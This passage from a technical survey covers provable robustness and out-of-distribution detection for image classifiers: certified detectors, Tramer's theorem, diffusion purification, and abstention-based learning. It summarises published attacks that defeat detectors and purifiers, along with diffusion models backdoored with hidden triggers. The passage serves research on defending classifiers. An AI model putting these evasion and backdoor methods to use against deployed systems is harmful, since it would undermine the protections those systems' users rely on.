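Pixel values have a fixed range, so an attacker can't scale a picture without limit, and the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. It does apply to unbounded inputs, such as unscaled sensor readings, unless the system checks their size first. For images, the evidence of overconfidence comes from experiments, including those with fooling images.

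Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, corrected the behaviour far from the data by adding two density models to the classifier. One estimates how common an input is among natural inputs, p(x | in), and the other how common it is among outliers, p(x | out), where outliers are inputs unrelated to the task. With K labels, and with q(y | x) for the original network's confidence in label y, the new confidence is

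[q(y | x) p(x | in) + (λ/K) p(x | out)] / [p(x | in) + λ p(x | out)].

The weight λ reflects how common outliers are expected to be. The original confidence remains almost unchanged where the natural density dominates, while every label gets a confidence near 1/K where the outlier density dominates. Both densities are sums of bell-shaped curves, and the theorem requires every outlier curve to be wider than every natural one. Wider curves fall off more slowly, so the outlier density dominates far from the data and the confidence approaches 1/K.

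The same model also gives a limit for a whole ball of inputs. If b is an upper bound on p(x | in)/p(x | out) throughout the ball, no confidence there can exceed

(1/K)(1 + Kb/λ)/(1 + b/λ).

With ten labels and λ = 1, this bound is 10.9% for b = 0.01 but 55% for b = 1. The guarantee is therefore strong where natural inputs are clearly rarer than outliers, and weak where the two have similar densities. Meinke and Hein searched balls around random noise for high-confidence inputs, using balls in which their own model's confidence was provably below 1.1/K. Every other detector they tested failed on at least one dataset.

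### Certificates around outliers

An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs unlike the training data. Random noise is easy to flag, but the detector also has to handle meaningful pictures that don't belong to the task. Developers often train a network to have low confidence on a large collection of such pictures, but an attacker can raise that confidence again with a small edit to the picture.

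Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, measured how much such edits reduce the AUC, the probability that a random natural image gets a higher confidence than a random outlier. A network trained on CIFAR-10 in the usual way, with outliers, had an AUC of 97.6% against photographs of house numbers. The AUC fell to 3.7% when an attacker could change each pixel value in those photographs by up to 0.01.

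The GOOD method uses bound propagation to compute an upper limit on a network's confidence throughout an ℓ∞ ball around an outlier, and trains the network to keep that limit low. For one picture of a chimpanzee, which is not a CIFAR-10 class, the network's confidence in any label was provably below 22.7% everywhere in a ball of radius 0.01. With ten labels, confidence in the top label is always at least 10%.

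Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, separated the two tasks. Their system, ProoD, combines an ordinary classifier with a small certified network that estimates the probability that an input belongs to the task. If this estimate is at most s throughout a ball, the combined confidence there is at most

1/K + ((K − 1)/K) s,

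whatever the classifier does. With ten labels and s = 0.2, the limit is 28%.

The table gives results for both methods in per cent. To calculate the guaranteed AUC, the researchers replaced each outlier's confidence with the proven upper limit for its ball. GOOD-100 applies the training limit to every outlier and GOOD-80 to the easiest 80%. SVHN is a collection of house-number photographs.

| Method | Natural images | Outliers | Radius | AUC, unedited outliers | Guaranteed AUC |
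|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD-100 | MNIST | Greyscale CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| GOOD-100 | MNIST | Handwritten letters | 0.3 | 99.0 | 3.3 |
| GOOD-100 | SVHN | Photographs of classrooms | 0.03 | 99.9 | 98.9 |
| GOOD-80 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 85.6 | 42.3 |
| ProoD | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 89.8 | 46.1 |
| ProoD | Restricted ImageNet | Flowers | 0.01 | 96.9 | 57.5 |
| ProoD | Restricted ImageNet | Aircraft | 0.01 | 99.8 | 67.4 |

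These guarantees reduce accuracy on ordinary images only slightly. ProoD labelled 94.99% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.01% for a standard network. The certified classifiers described earlier lost far more accuracy, but they had to give stable answers around natural images, while GOOD and ProoD certify only low confidence around outliers.

### From an AUC to a pass rate

A high AUC doesn't necessarily mean that few outliers get through. Suppose the system sets its threshold so that it accepts 95% of natural images. An outlier that passes has a confidence at or above the threshold, so at most 95% of natural images can beat it. If a share β of the outliers pass, the AUC is at most 1 − 0.05β, which gives

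β ≤ 20 (1 − AUC).

An AUC of 95% is therefore possible even if every outlier passes. The guaranteed AUC of 98.9% for classrooms limits the pass rate to 22%, and the 99.4% for greyscale photographs limits it to 12%. For the other five rows, the formula gives no useful limit. Meinke and colleagues also calculated the pass rate directly at this threshold and concluded that no method they knew of, including their own, could give useful guarantees.

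Even the 22% applies only to classroom photographs and edits of up to 0.03. Each certificate still covers a neighbourhood around one input, which is now an outlier that researchers chose. An attacker can start from a different kind of picture or make a larger edit. As with certificates around natural images, these neighbourhoods cover almost none of the input space.

The attacker may also choose the best outlier from a collection. Meinke and colleagues considered scoring detectors on the worst outlier instead of the average one, but rejected this as uninteresting because a single confident mistake would bring the score close to zero. Their choice makes sense for comparing methods, but if 22% of classroom photographs can pass after a small edit, an attacker who tries ten random ones has up to a 92% chance of finding one that passes.

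### Strange pictures and realistic ones

A fooling image looks like static or an abstract pattern, so it has visible features that a detector could look for. Existing detectors may miss many fooling images, but people can tell that such a picture shows no school bus, which suggests that a good enough detector could too.

Even a perfect test of realism should accept a realistic picture that an attacker generates, since an innocent user could submit an identical one.

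Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that no detector should be expected to separate handwritten letters from digits perfectly, because even people can't always tell an "l" from a 1. If someone writes an "l" to pass as a 1, a detector that rejects it must also reject genuine 1s that look the same.

A generator may leave statistical traces in a picture that a detector can measure. These traces can help a site enforce a ban on generated pictures, but they don't show whether someone chose a picture to cause an error. An attacker could also search for a genuine photograph that the classifier mislabels, and that photograph would have no such traces.

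A detector can give only limited protection against that search. If a classifier mislabels a share e of natural images and the detector rejects a share r of them, at least e − r must be both mislabelled and accepted. ProoD's classifier for CIFAR-100 labelled 77.16% of test images correctly, so e is 22.84%. With a threshold that rejects 5% of natural images, at least 17.84% are accepted with a wrong label, even if the classifier mislabelled every image the detector rejects. An attacker who draws random pictures from the same source will find one of these in fewer than six tries on average. Rejecting more of the doubtful images would lower that share, but the system would then be abstaining because it expects an error, not because the input doesn't belong.

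### Attackers who know about the detector

Detectors often do much better in their first tests than in later ones. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors of small adversarial edits, proposed in seven papers over about a year. An attacker who knew the detector and targeted it could defeat all ten.

One of the detectors was a classifier with an extra label for attack images. On MNIST, it caught 98.5% of images from a strong attack that ignored the detector. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack on the detector itself, looking for images that it would label as a particular wrong digit instead of as an attack. The attack succeeded every time, and the average ℓ2 size of the edit rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. On CIFAR-10, even when the attack ignored the detector, catching 70% of attack images meant rejecting 40% of natural images.

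The same thing happened later with out-of-distribution detectors. The ATOM paper reported near-perfect results against edits of up to 8/255 for its detector, which was trained on difficult outliers. Meinke and colleagues attacked the published CIFAR-10 model with a wider range of methods and a smaller limit of 0.01. Its AUC against images of house numbers fell from 99.6% to 8.6%.

### Detecting an edit is nearly as hard as ignoring it

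Tramèr (2021) showed in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that there is a limit to how much easier it is to reject an edited image than to label it correctly. He counts a detector as robust on a natural input x, up to distance ε, if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every input within ε of x. He constructs from any such detector a classifier that never abstains and correctly labels every input within ε/2 of x.

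When an input x̂ arrives, the classifier runs the detector and uses its label if there is one. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and uses the detector's label for that input instead. An acceptable input must exist, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂. Whatever input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, and the detector never accepts an input with a wrong label within that distance, so the classifier's answer is correct.

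Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust up to ε. The detector rejects any input within ε/2 of another input that the classifier labels differently. It may reject more of the natural inputs, since its ordinary accuracy is only guaranteed to match the classifier's robust accuracy.

Several conditions limit what follows from these theorems.

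- The distance must obey the triangle inequality, which the first proof uses when it adds the two halves. Tramèr notes that the usual measure of sticker attacks, the number of adjacent pixels changed, doesn't obey it.
- The attacker's input must lie within ε of a natural input drawn from the ordinary source.
- The search through the ball may take an impractical amount of computation, so the theorems don't provide a usable classifier.
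- The construction needs no extra training data. Tramèr argues that data, rather than computing power, seems to be what limits robust classifiers, but he has no proof that unlimited computation wouldn't help.

The result is most useful for checking whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible. Tramèr took the published claims for 14 detectors and compared each with the best known classifier at half the distance. For 12 of them, the claim implied a classifier far better than any that existed. One CIFAR-10 detector was claimed to have 75% robust accuracy against ℓ2 edits of up to 2.9. This would imply a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known figure was 30%. Most of the 14 had been tested only against attacks that didn't adapt to the detector.

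Certified results closely match the predicted factor of two. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier reached 39% at an ℓ∞ distance of 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. When both distances were doubled, the classifier reached 33% at 8/255 and the detector reached 32% at 16/255.

The theorems don't apply to inputs made from scratch, because these need not be within ε of a natural input. The theorems therefore don't rule out a good detector of fooling images. They also allow GOOD and ProoD to certify low confidence around outliers without a matching advance in robust classification.

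### Cleaning the input instead of rejecting it

A defender might also try to turn a suspicious input back into a natural one. In diffusion purification, the system adds noise to the received picture, removes the noise with a diffusion model, and classifies the result. The added noise should obscure the attacker's edit, and the diffusion model should produce a picture that looks like its training data.

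*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, NeurIPS 2025) argues that this reasoning treats the diffusion model as if attackers couldn't influence it. The model is a neural network, and its output depends on the picture the attacker supplies. An attacker who traces the classifier's error back through every denoising step can find edits that steer the model towards a picture the classifier will mislabel.

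Earlier tests had made purification look stronger for two reasons. Software mistakes gave attackers inaccurate directions for their edits, and researchers usually purified each finished attack image only once. Purification adds random noise, so an image that fails once may succeed the next time. If each purification has a 20% chance of leading to an error, an attacker who can submit the same image ten times has an 89% chance of at least one success.

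Kassis and colleagues found robust accuracies below 17.19% once the software was corrected and several purifications were counted. Purifying several copies and taking a majority vote helped somewhat against ordinary norm-limited edits. They then used smooth edits, which change many neighbouring pixels together and are harder to remove with noise. These edits reduced robust accuracy to about 0%, even with voting. The experiments did not test purifiers with randomized smoothing certificates, whose guarantees still hold within the certified radius.

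Earlier and later work supports the view that purification doesn't simply restore the clean picture. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) traced most of the protection to randomness, which makes a good attack direction harder to find. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared how purifiers responded to many small edits and found that the purifiers smoothed an edit more often than they reversed it.

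*TARO* (2026) repeated the smooth attack on CIFAR-10, and two standard purifiers scored 0.0%. The paper's own purifier was substantially more robust, both to a direct attack and to images made against one of the other purifiers. The researchers who designed the defence also ran these tests, so independent attacks would be better evidence.

The diffusion model used for defence can also be compromised. Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Watch the Watchers! On the Security Risks of Robustness-Enhancing Diffusion Models*, altered diffusion models to behave normally on clean inputs but steer any input with a hidden trigger towards a result the attacker chose. This substantially reduced both accuracy after purification and certified accuracy. Developers who download a diffusion model for defence therefore need evidence of where it came from.

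Purification is even less suited to realistic inputs made from scratch. It moves a picture towards the kind the diffusion model was trained to produce, and a picture from a similar generator is probably already of that kind. The added noise may disrupt an attack that depends on fine detail, but purification isn't designed to change a clear picture of an oddly shaped cat that the classifier labels as a dog.

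### What pass rate could developers claim?

The claim about mixed streams of inputs requires a value for β, the share of inputs made from scratch that a check accepts. Developers can justify very different values of β depending on what the attacker sends.

A value can be proven only for a population like the one in the certificate. The developers of a house-number reader could claim that at most 22% of classroom photographs, edited by up to 0.03, would pass a threshold that accepts 95% of natural images. They would have to state the collection, the radius and the threshold, and allow for sampling error. The claim would not cover other kinds of input, which most attackers would probably use too.

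For fooling images, the evidence has to come from trials. The developers should fix the detector and its threshold, give testers full details of both, and let them design new inputs within stated limits on time and submissions. Counting successful teams is safer than counting successful images, because a team that finds one such image can usually make many more. If 20 independent teams all fail, the developers can be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of similar teams would succeed under the same limits. To lower that figure to 5%, 59 teams would all have to fail. Neither figure applies to attackers who have more time or use a method that none of the teams knew.

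Reviewers can use Tramèr's comparison to assess a developer's claimed detection rate for small edits to natural images. If the claimed rate at ε is far higher than what the best robust classifier achieves at ε/2, the claim needs exceptionally strong evidence. A high detection rate against fixed attacks is not enough.

For realistic generated pictures, a cautious developer should assume that the detector accepts them as often as it accepts natural images, unless trials against informed attackers show otherwise. With a threshold that accepts 95% of natural images, β is then 0.95. In the earlier example, where 1% of inputs were made from scratch and certified accuracy was 70%, the bound on all errors becomes

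0.99 × 0.30 + 0.01 × 0.95 = 30.65%,

compared with 30.7% without any detector. A single realistic attack picture could still succeed up to 95% of the time.

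## Guarantees that cover more than small edits

A proof that relied on a weaker assumption about where inputs come from could be stronger evidence than trials of a detector. Some proofs cover a wider range of changes to a picture. Others hold at every possible input but guarantee less, and still others allow any input but let the classifier abstain.

### Rotations, colour shifts and latent codes

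Even small rotations are large changes in pixel distance, so ordinary certificates rarely cover them. *CC-Cert* (Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues, 2021) bounds the probability that a random rotation, shift, rescaling, or change of brightness or contrast will alter a classifier's answer.

Their method starts with a picture and the classifier's confidences for it. Let m be half the gap between the two highest confidences. If these are 80% and 10%, m is 0.35. The method applies a random transformation and records Z, the largest change in any label's confidence. If Z is below m, the answer stays the same, because the top confidence falls by less than m and every other one rises by less than m. For any positive number t,

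P(Z ≥ m) ≤ E[exp(tZ)] / exp(tm),

so an estimate of the average on the right gives an upper limit on the probability of a changed answer. Pautov and colleagues estimate it from 30 groups of 200 random transformations, take the largest of the 30 results and divide it by 0.9 as a safety margin. On CIFAR-10 they allowed rotations of up to 10° either way, shifts of up to 20% of the picture's width, and brightness or contrast changes of up to 40%. On MNIST the limits were 50°, 30% and 50%.

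The result is a probability over random transformations, but an attacker can choose the angle. A limit of 1% for rotations between −10° and 10° still allows a 0.2° range of harmful angles, which an attacker who can test the classifier will probably find. Very small limits are also less reliable. If one rotation in 10,000 changes the answer, there is a 55% chance that none of the 6,000 sampled rotations does, and the calculated limit could then be far too low. The theorem behind the method excludes this case by assuming that exp(tZ) doesn't vary too widely around its average. Extensions of randomized smoothing can cover every angle in a range, but they certify only the smoothed classifier, which is much slower.

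A generator's latent code could describe richer changes, such as a different viewpoint or style of handwriting. If a generator g turns a code z into a picture and f classifies the picture, then f(g(z)) is a classifier of codes, and the usual methods can certify it within some radius of z. But the certificate covers only the pictures that g produces from codes within that radius. To use it on a photograph, the defender would need a code that reproduces the photograph exactly, because a certificate around an approximate match may not cover the photograph itself. The radius also has to be small enough that all the pictures it covers have the same correct label.

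All these certificates still assume a starting picture or code that the attacker didn't choose. Song and colleagues' attack starts each search from a new random code, so even its first picture may lie outside every region the defender has certified.

### No conflicting answers nearby

Another kind of guarantee doesn't depend on a starting picture. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) defines a classifier as globally robust at distance ε if, for any two inputs within ε of each other, it either gives both the same label or abstains on at least one. The definition covers every pair of inputs, including static and pictures made from scratch.

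Their networks, GloRo Nets, use Lipschitz constants to decide when to abstain. Suppose label j has the highest score, yⱼ, and the score of each label i can change by at most Kᵢ per unit of distance. The network computes

y⊥ = max over i ≠ j of [yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε]

and abstains unless yⱼ is larger. Within distance ε, yⱼ can fall by at most Kⱼε and yᵢ can rise by at most Kᵢε, so no other label can overtake j if the network answers. A network that applies this test at ε/2 is globally robust at ε, by the same reasoning as the separation bound for spoofed certificates.

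When the test used an ℓ2 distance of 36/255 (about 0.14), the network correctly classified 58.4% of CIFAR-10 test images, counting abstentions as errors. Without the test, its accuracy was 77.0%. On Tiny ImageNet the figures were 22.4% and 35.5%. The test adds very little computation, because the developers can calculate the Lipschitz bounds once, after training. The network certified the CIFAR-10 test set in 0.4 seconds, while randomized smoothing took more than ten hours. But *Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) points out that an easily computed Lipschitz bound may be loose, which makes the network abstain more often than necessary.

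Global robustness needs no assumption about where inputs come from, but it doesn't show that any label is right. A constant classifier, which gives every input the same label, meets the definition at every distance. A GloRo Net abstains near the boundaries between its labels, and an unfamiliar picture may be far from all of them. Leino and colleagues ideally want the network to abstain only on inputs unlike the data. Their training method penalizes abstention on training images, but it doesn't teach the network to abstain on static, so an attacker's picture can still receive a spoofed certificate.

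### Arbitrary inputs and the option to abstain

To prove that answers to arbitrary inputs are mostly right, researchers need some other assumption connecting those inputs to the training data. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the correct labels follow a rule from a known class of limited complexity.

In this setting, every input has a correct answer of yes or no, given by an unknown rule f in a class C. The learning algorithm, or learner, receives n natural training examples with correct labels and picks a rule h from C that fits them. Then n natural test inputs are drawn. The attacker sees these, the training data, h and the learner's code, and may replace any number of the test inputs with anything. The learner then examines the whole batch, without labels, and decides which inputs to classify with h and which to abstain on.

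Goldwasser and colleagues limit the learner's error rate and its rejection rate. The error rate is the share of the batch that the learner answers wrongly. The rejection rate is the share of the original natural inputs, including those the attacker replaced, on which the learner would abstain. Abstention on the attacker's own inputs has no limit, because it may be the right response to all of them.

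### An interval on a line

Suppose each input is a single number, and the correct answer is "yes" exactly when the number lies in some interval from a to b. The training data contain "yes" at 4, 5 and 6 and "no" at 1 and 9. The interval must then begin after 1 but no later than 4, and end no earlier than 6 but before 9. Every rule that fits the data therefore answers "yes" from 4 to 6 and "no" at 1 or below and at 9 or above. The rules disagree between 1 and 4 and between 6 and 9.

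A learner that abstains wherever these rules disagree makes no errors, whatever the attacker submits. It abstains if the attacker sends 7, but answers "no" to 1,000,000, even though that number is far from all the training data. This answer is correct because the true rule is an interval.

The learner also rarely abstains on natural inputs. Suppose we sort n training examples together with one new natural input. If the training data include a "yes", the new input can fall in a region of disagreement only if it is directly next to one of the interval's two ends, and at most four numbers are. All n + 1 numbers come from the same source, so the chance of this is at most 4/(n + 1), or 0.4% for 999 training examples.

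This strategy fails if every training example is a "no". The true interval could then be any short stretch between neighbouring examples, so the rules disagree about every new number and the learner would have to abstain on all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this by having the learner count the batch inputs in each gap between training examples. It abstains in any gap that holds more than k of them and answers "no" elsewhere. The true interval fits inside a single gap, so the learner makes at most k errors. If k is 10, the learner abstains on all 500 numbers when an attacker sends 500 from one gap, but an attacker who sends only ten may succeed with all of them.

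The example works only if the assumption about the class is correct. If the correct answer were also "yes" between 20 and 30, a learner that assumed a single interval would answer "no" to 25, and the attacker could send 25 every time.

### The algorithm and its bounds

For more complicated classes, abstaining on every disagreement is usually impractical. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a 1990 result by Jyrki Kivinen, who showed that a learner that never errs and rarely abstains can need exponentially many examples, even when the rules are rectangles. Their algorithm, Rejectron, therefore allows a small error rate, ε.

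1. Choose a rule h from C that makes as few errors as possible on the training examples.
2. Among the rules that agree with h on every training example, find the rule c that disagrees with h on the largest share of the batch, counting only inputs on which the learner hasn't already decided to abstain.
3. If that share is at most ε, stop. Otherwise, abstain wherever c and h disagree, and return to step 2.

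Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. When the algorithm stops, the learner answers at most a fraction ε of the batch wrongly. If it answered more wrongly, the true rule f would agree with h on all the training examples and disagree with it on those errors. Step 2 would then have found f, or a rule with even more disagreements, and the algorithm would not have stopped.

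Rejectron is unlikely to abstain on natural inputs because it never abstains on a training example. If the abstention region contained a large share of natural inputs, some training examples would almost certainly have fallen in it. This reasoning holds for every region the algorithm might choose because C has limited complexity.

The measure of complexity is the VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of points that rules in the class can label in every possible way. For intervals it is 2, since no interval can contain the outer two of three points without the middle one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate and the rejection rate are both at most

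ε* = √((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ).

With d = 2, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, this gives 7.6%, and with a million examples, 0.9%. Developers can also choose a lower error limit in exchange for more rejections. With a million examples, lowering it to 0.1% raises the limit on rejections to 8.4%.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no learner can do much better in general. For every d, there is a class on which the expected sum of the two rates is at least a constant times √(d/n). In ordinary learning, where test inputs come from the same source as the training data, the error falls roughly as d/n. Protection against arbitrary inputs can therefore require far more data, since halving √(d/n) takes four times as many examples instead of twice as many.

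The error limit applies to the whole batch, so it is weak against attackers who supply only a small share of the inputs. If attackers supply half the batch, an error limit of 7.6% means at most 15.2% of their inputs succeed. If they supply 1%, all their inputs could succeed without exceeding the limit. In the notation of the mixed-stream claim, the theorem shows only that β ≤ ε*/ρ.

Having a batch of test inputs is most useful when an attacker repeats nearly the same input many times. Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters. For each letter, their simulated attacker found one image that the classifier mislabelled and made 3,000 copies, each with one pixel changed slightly. These copies made up half of a test batch. The researchers then trained a second model to distinguish the batch from the training images, and the classifier abstained on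 images that this model confidently assigned to the batch. With a suitable threshold, the method made few errors and rejected few natural letters.

SelectiveNet, a method that decides when to abstain without seeing the batch, had an error rate of 0.02% on natural letters and 76.78% in the attack test. The higher figure can't cover the whole batch, because half of it was natural letters. The experiment didn't test an attacker who sends a different image each time, which would be harder to spot than thousands of near-copies.

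### Do the assumptions hold for images?

A developer can state the class of possible rules for intervals in one line, but nobody can do this for the rule people use to recognise a school bus. The class has to include a rule that is right on every input an attacker might send, not only on the natural photographs that an ordinary accuracy test covers. The rule also has to handle inputs with no correct label. Static, for example, has no correct label among 1,000 object names, although the question "Does this picture show a school bus?" does have an answer for it.

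A larger class is more likely to contain the true rule, but it needs more data. For a class of neural networks with a VC dimension of one million, which is not large for modern networks, the formula gives an ε* of 5% only with about 29 billion labelled examples and an equally large test batch. Neural networks often learn from far fewer examples than such formulas require, but the evidence for this comes mainly from natural test inputs and doesn't replace the proof when an attacker chooses the inputs.

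The algorithm also has to find the best-fitting rule in the class, which is computationally intractable in general, even for some very simple classes. Ordinary neural network training isn't guaranteed to find it.

The labels must also be correct. The proof still works if an attacker adds correctly labelled training examples, but wrong labels do much more damage. If the best rule in the class is wrong on a share η of both the training and test distributions, no learner can guarantee an expected sum of errors and rejections below √(η/8), which is 3.5% for η = 1%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove much higher limits for Rejectron, about 30% for errors and 57% for rejections with η = 1% and unlimited data. If the wrong labels are random, a learner can first correct them using many extra examples. But an attacker can concentrate on inputs where the best rule is wrong, and η may then be close to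 100% on the attacker's inputs.

The easiest assumption to check is that inputs can be collected into a batch. A website can hold uploads for an hour. Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest that an image filter could run again each day and flag suspicious groups of images it had already processed. A car or a door lock can't wait for the next 10,000 pictures before it acts, so a later review may reveal an attack but can't undo its effects.

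### What forced abstention costs

The rejection limit holds whatever the attacker puts in the batch, so flooding the system can't raise the abstention rate on natural inputs above ε*. But a limit of 7.6% would still let the system refuse 76,000 of a million legitimate uploads a day. Someone would have to review them, or the users would get no answer.

The average can also hide differences in how often the system refuses pictures from different groups. If one group makes up 5% of users and has few pictures in the training data, the system could refuse every picture from that group and stay within the limit. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that abstaining at different rates for different groups can do harm, and that developers might use abstention as an excuse not to collect representative data. Their example is software that classifies gender from photographs of faces and performs badly on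 dark-skinned people. In that case, they advise collecting more diverse data or not using machine learning, rather than relying on their method.

Inputs can also change without an attacker. If a new phone gives every photograph a slightly different texture, the learner may be able to tell all the new photographs from the training data, and the guarantee then allows it to abstain on every one. In medicine, abstaining could be useful at first, since a group of strange scans may reveal a new disease, but the hospital would still need someone to read the scans.

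### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

Later researchers looked for algorithms that don't depend on finding the best-fitting rule. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) lets the learner accept or reject the test set as a whole. If the learner accepts, it must return a rule whose error on the test distribution is at most ε. If the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it must accept. Both requirements may fail with a small probability δ.

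One of their algorithms compares moments, which are averages of products of input values, such as the average of x₁x₂. It rejects the test set if the average of any product of up to k values differs noticeably from the average expected under the training distribution. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training data and uses the polynomial's sign as the answer. For suitable classes, such as small decision trees, matching moments are enough to prove that the polynomial also works on the test inputs.

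This approach makes no assumption about the distribution of test inputs, but it needs a strong one about the training inputs, such as that they follow a Gaussian distribution, which photographs don't. The number of moments also grows quickly, since a picture with 784 pixels has about 16 billion different products of four pixel values. Rejecting the whole set would be a serious weakness for an online service. The learner is only required to accept when the training and test distributions match, so an attacker who sends enough strange inputs could make it reject everyone's inputs.

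Two later papers address some of these limits. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2024) presents learning algorithms that also accept some harmless changes in the inputs. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, 2025) extends the approach to neural networks that predict a number instead of a class. Its proof still assumes that extreme values are very rare in the training distribution.

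*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that, without assumptions about the training distribution, rejecting whole test sets and choosing individual inputs to reject are equally hard, up to a reasonable amount of extra computation. When a learner rejects a test set, it has found some difference between the training and test inputs. The method uses that difference to divide the input space into regions and runs the learner again within each one. It keeps dividing a region until the learner accepts it or nearly all of its inputs come from just one of the two sources. The combined system then abstains only in regions that contain almost no training inputs.

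The equivalence also shows that some tasks are probably infeasible. Even for halfspaces, rules that split the input space with a single flat boundary, an efficient learner of either kind would solve a problem open for decades. But Klivans, Patel and colleagues showed that a learner can learn halfspaces efficiently, without assumptions about either distribution, if it can ask for the correct labels of inputs it chooses before it sees the test set. For images, people would have to label whatever pictures the algorithm constructed, and some might show nothing recognisable.

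### One input at a time

Many systems have to answer before a batch is available. In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) study a learner that receives T inputs one at a time. Each input is either drawn naturally or chosen by the attacker, and the learner is never told which. It answers or abstains, then receives the correct label. Every wrong answer counts against it, but abstentions count only on natural inputs. This setup needs neither a batch nor a separate training set, but the true rule must still belong to a class with a limited VC dimension d.

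For a learner that has a full description of the natural distribution, *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) lowered the limit on mistakes from the order of d² log T to the order of d log T. The learner keeps track of all the rules that fit the labels so far. It abstains if many rules would remain whichever label turned out to be right, and otherwise gives the answer that would leave more of them. Each mistake therefore rules out a substantial part of the remaining rules. For intervals and a million inputs, the formula allows at most 96 mistakes and an average of at most two abstentions on natural inputs, even if the attacker chose nearly all the inputs.

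A limit on the total number of mistakes stops an attacker from using the same weakness indefinitely, which a limit on the share of errors in a batch does not. But it works only because the correct label arrives after each mistake. If a shop never discovers that it paid a false refund, the learner doesn't improve and the customer can try again. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a processor that predicts which branch of a program will run next, where the correct label is available soon after. They also show that the learner does almost as well without labels after abstentions, but it still needs them after its answers.

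When the natural distribution is unknown, as it is for photographs, Blanchard and colleagues' learner makes on the order of T^α mistakes and dT^(1−α) abstentions on natural inputs. The developers choose α between 0 and 1. For a million inputs, with d = 2 and α = 1/2, this gives about 1,000 mistakes and 2,000 abstentions, ignoring constant factors. Blanchard and colleagues also prove that no learner can improve on this tradeoff by more than a constant factor for every class.

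These results assume that the attacker fixes all the inputs in advance. If the attacker adapts to the learner's answers, the limits for linear classifiers include an extra term on the order of p⁵ log⁵ T, where p is the number of values in each input. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so p⁵ alone is about 3 × 10¹⁴, which makes the limit useless for any realistic number of inputs.

All of these sequential guarantees assume correct labels. Heinzler (2025), in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, corrected some of the arguments in the 2023 paper and allowed each label to be wrong at random. A single label is then not enough to rule out a possible rule, so the learner has to decide when it has seen enough labels to do so. Her proof covers thresholds, which label every number on one side of a cut-off "yes", and she describes the obstacles to extending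 it to richer classes of rules.
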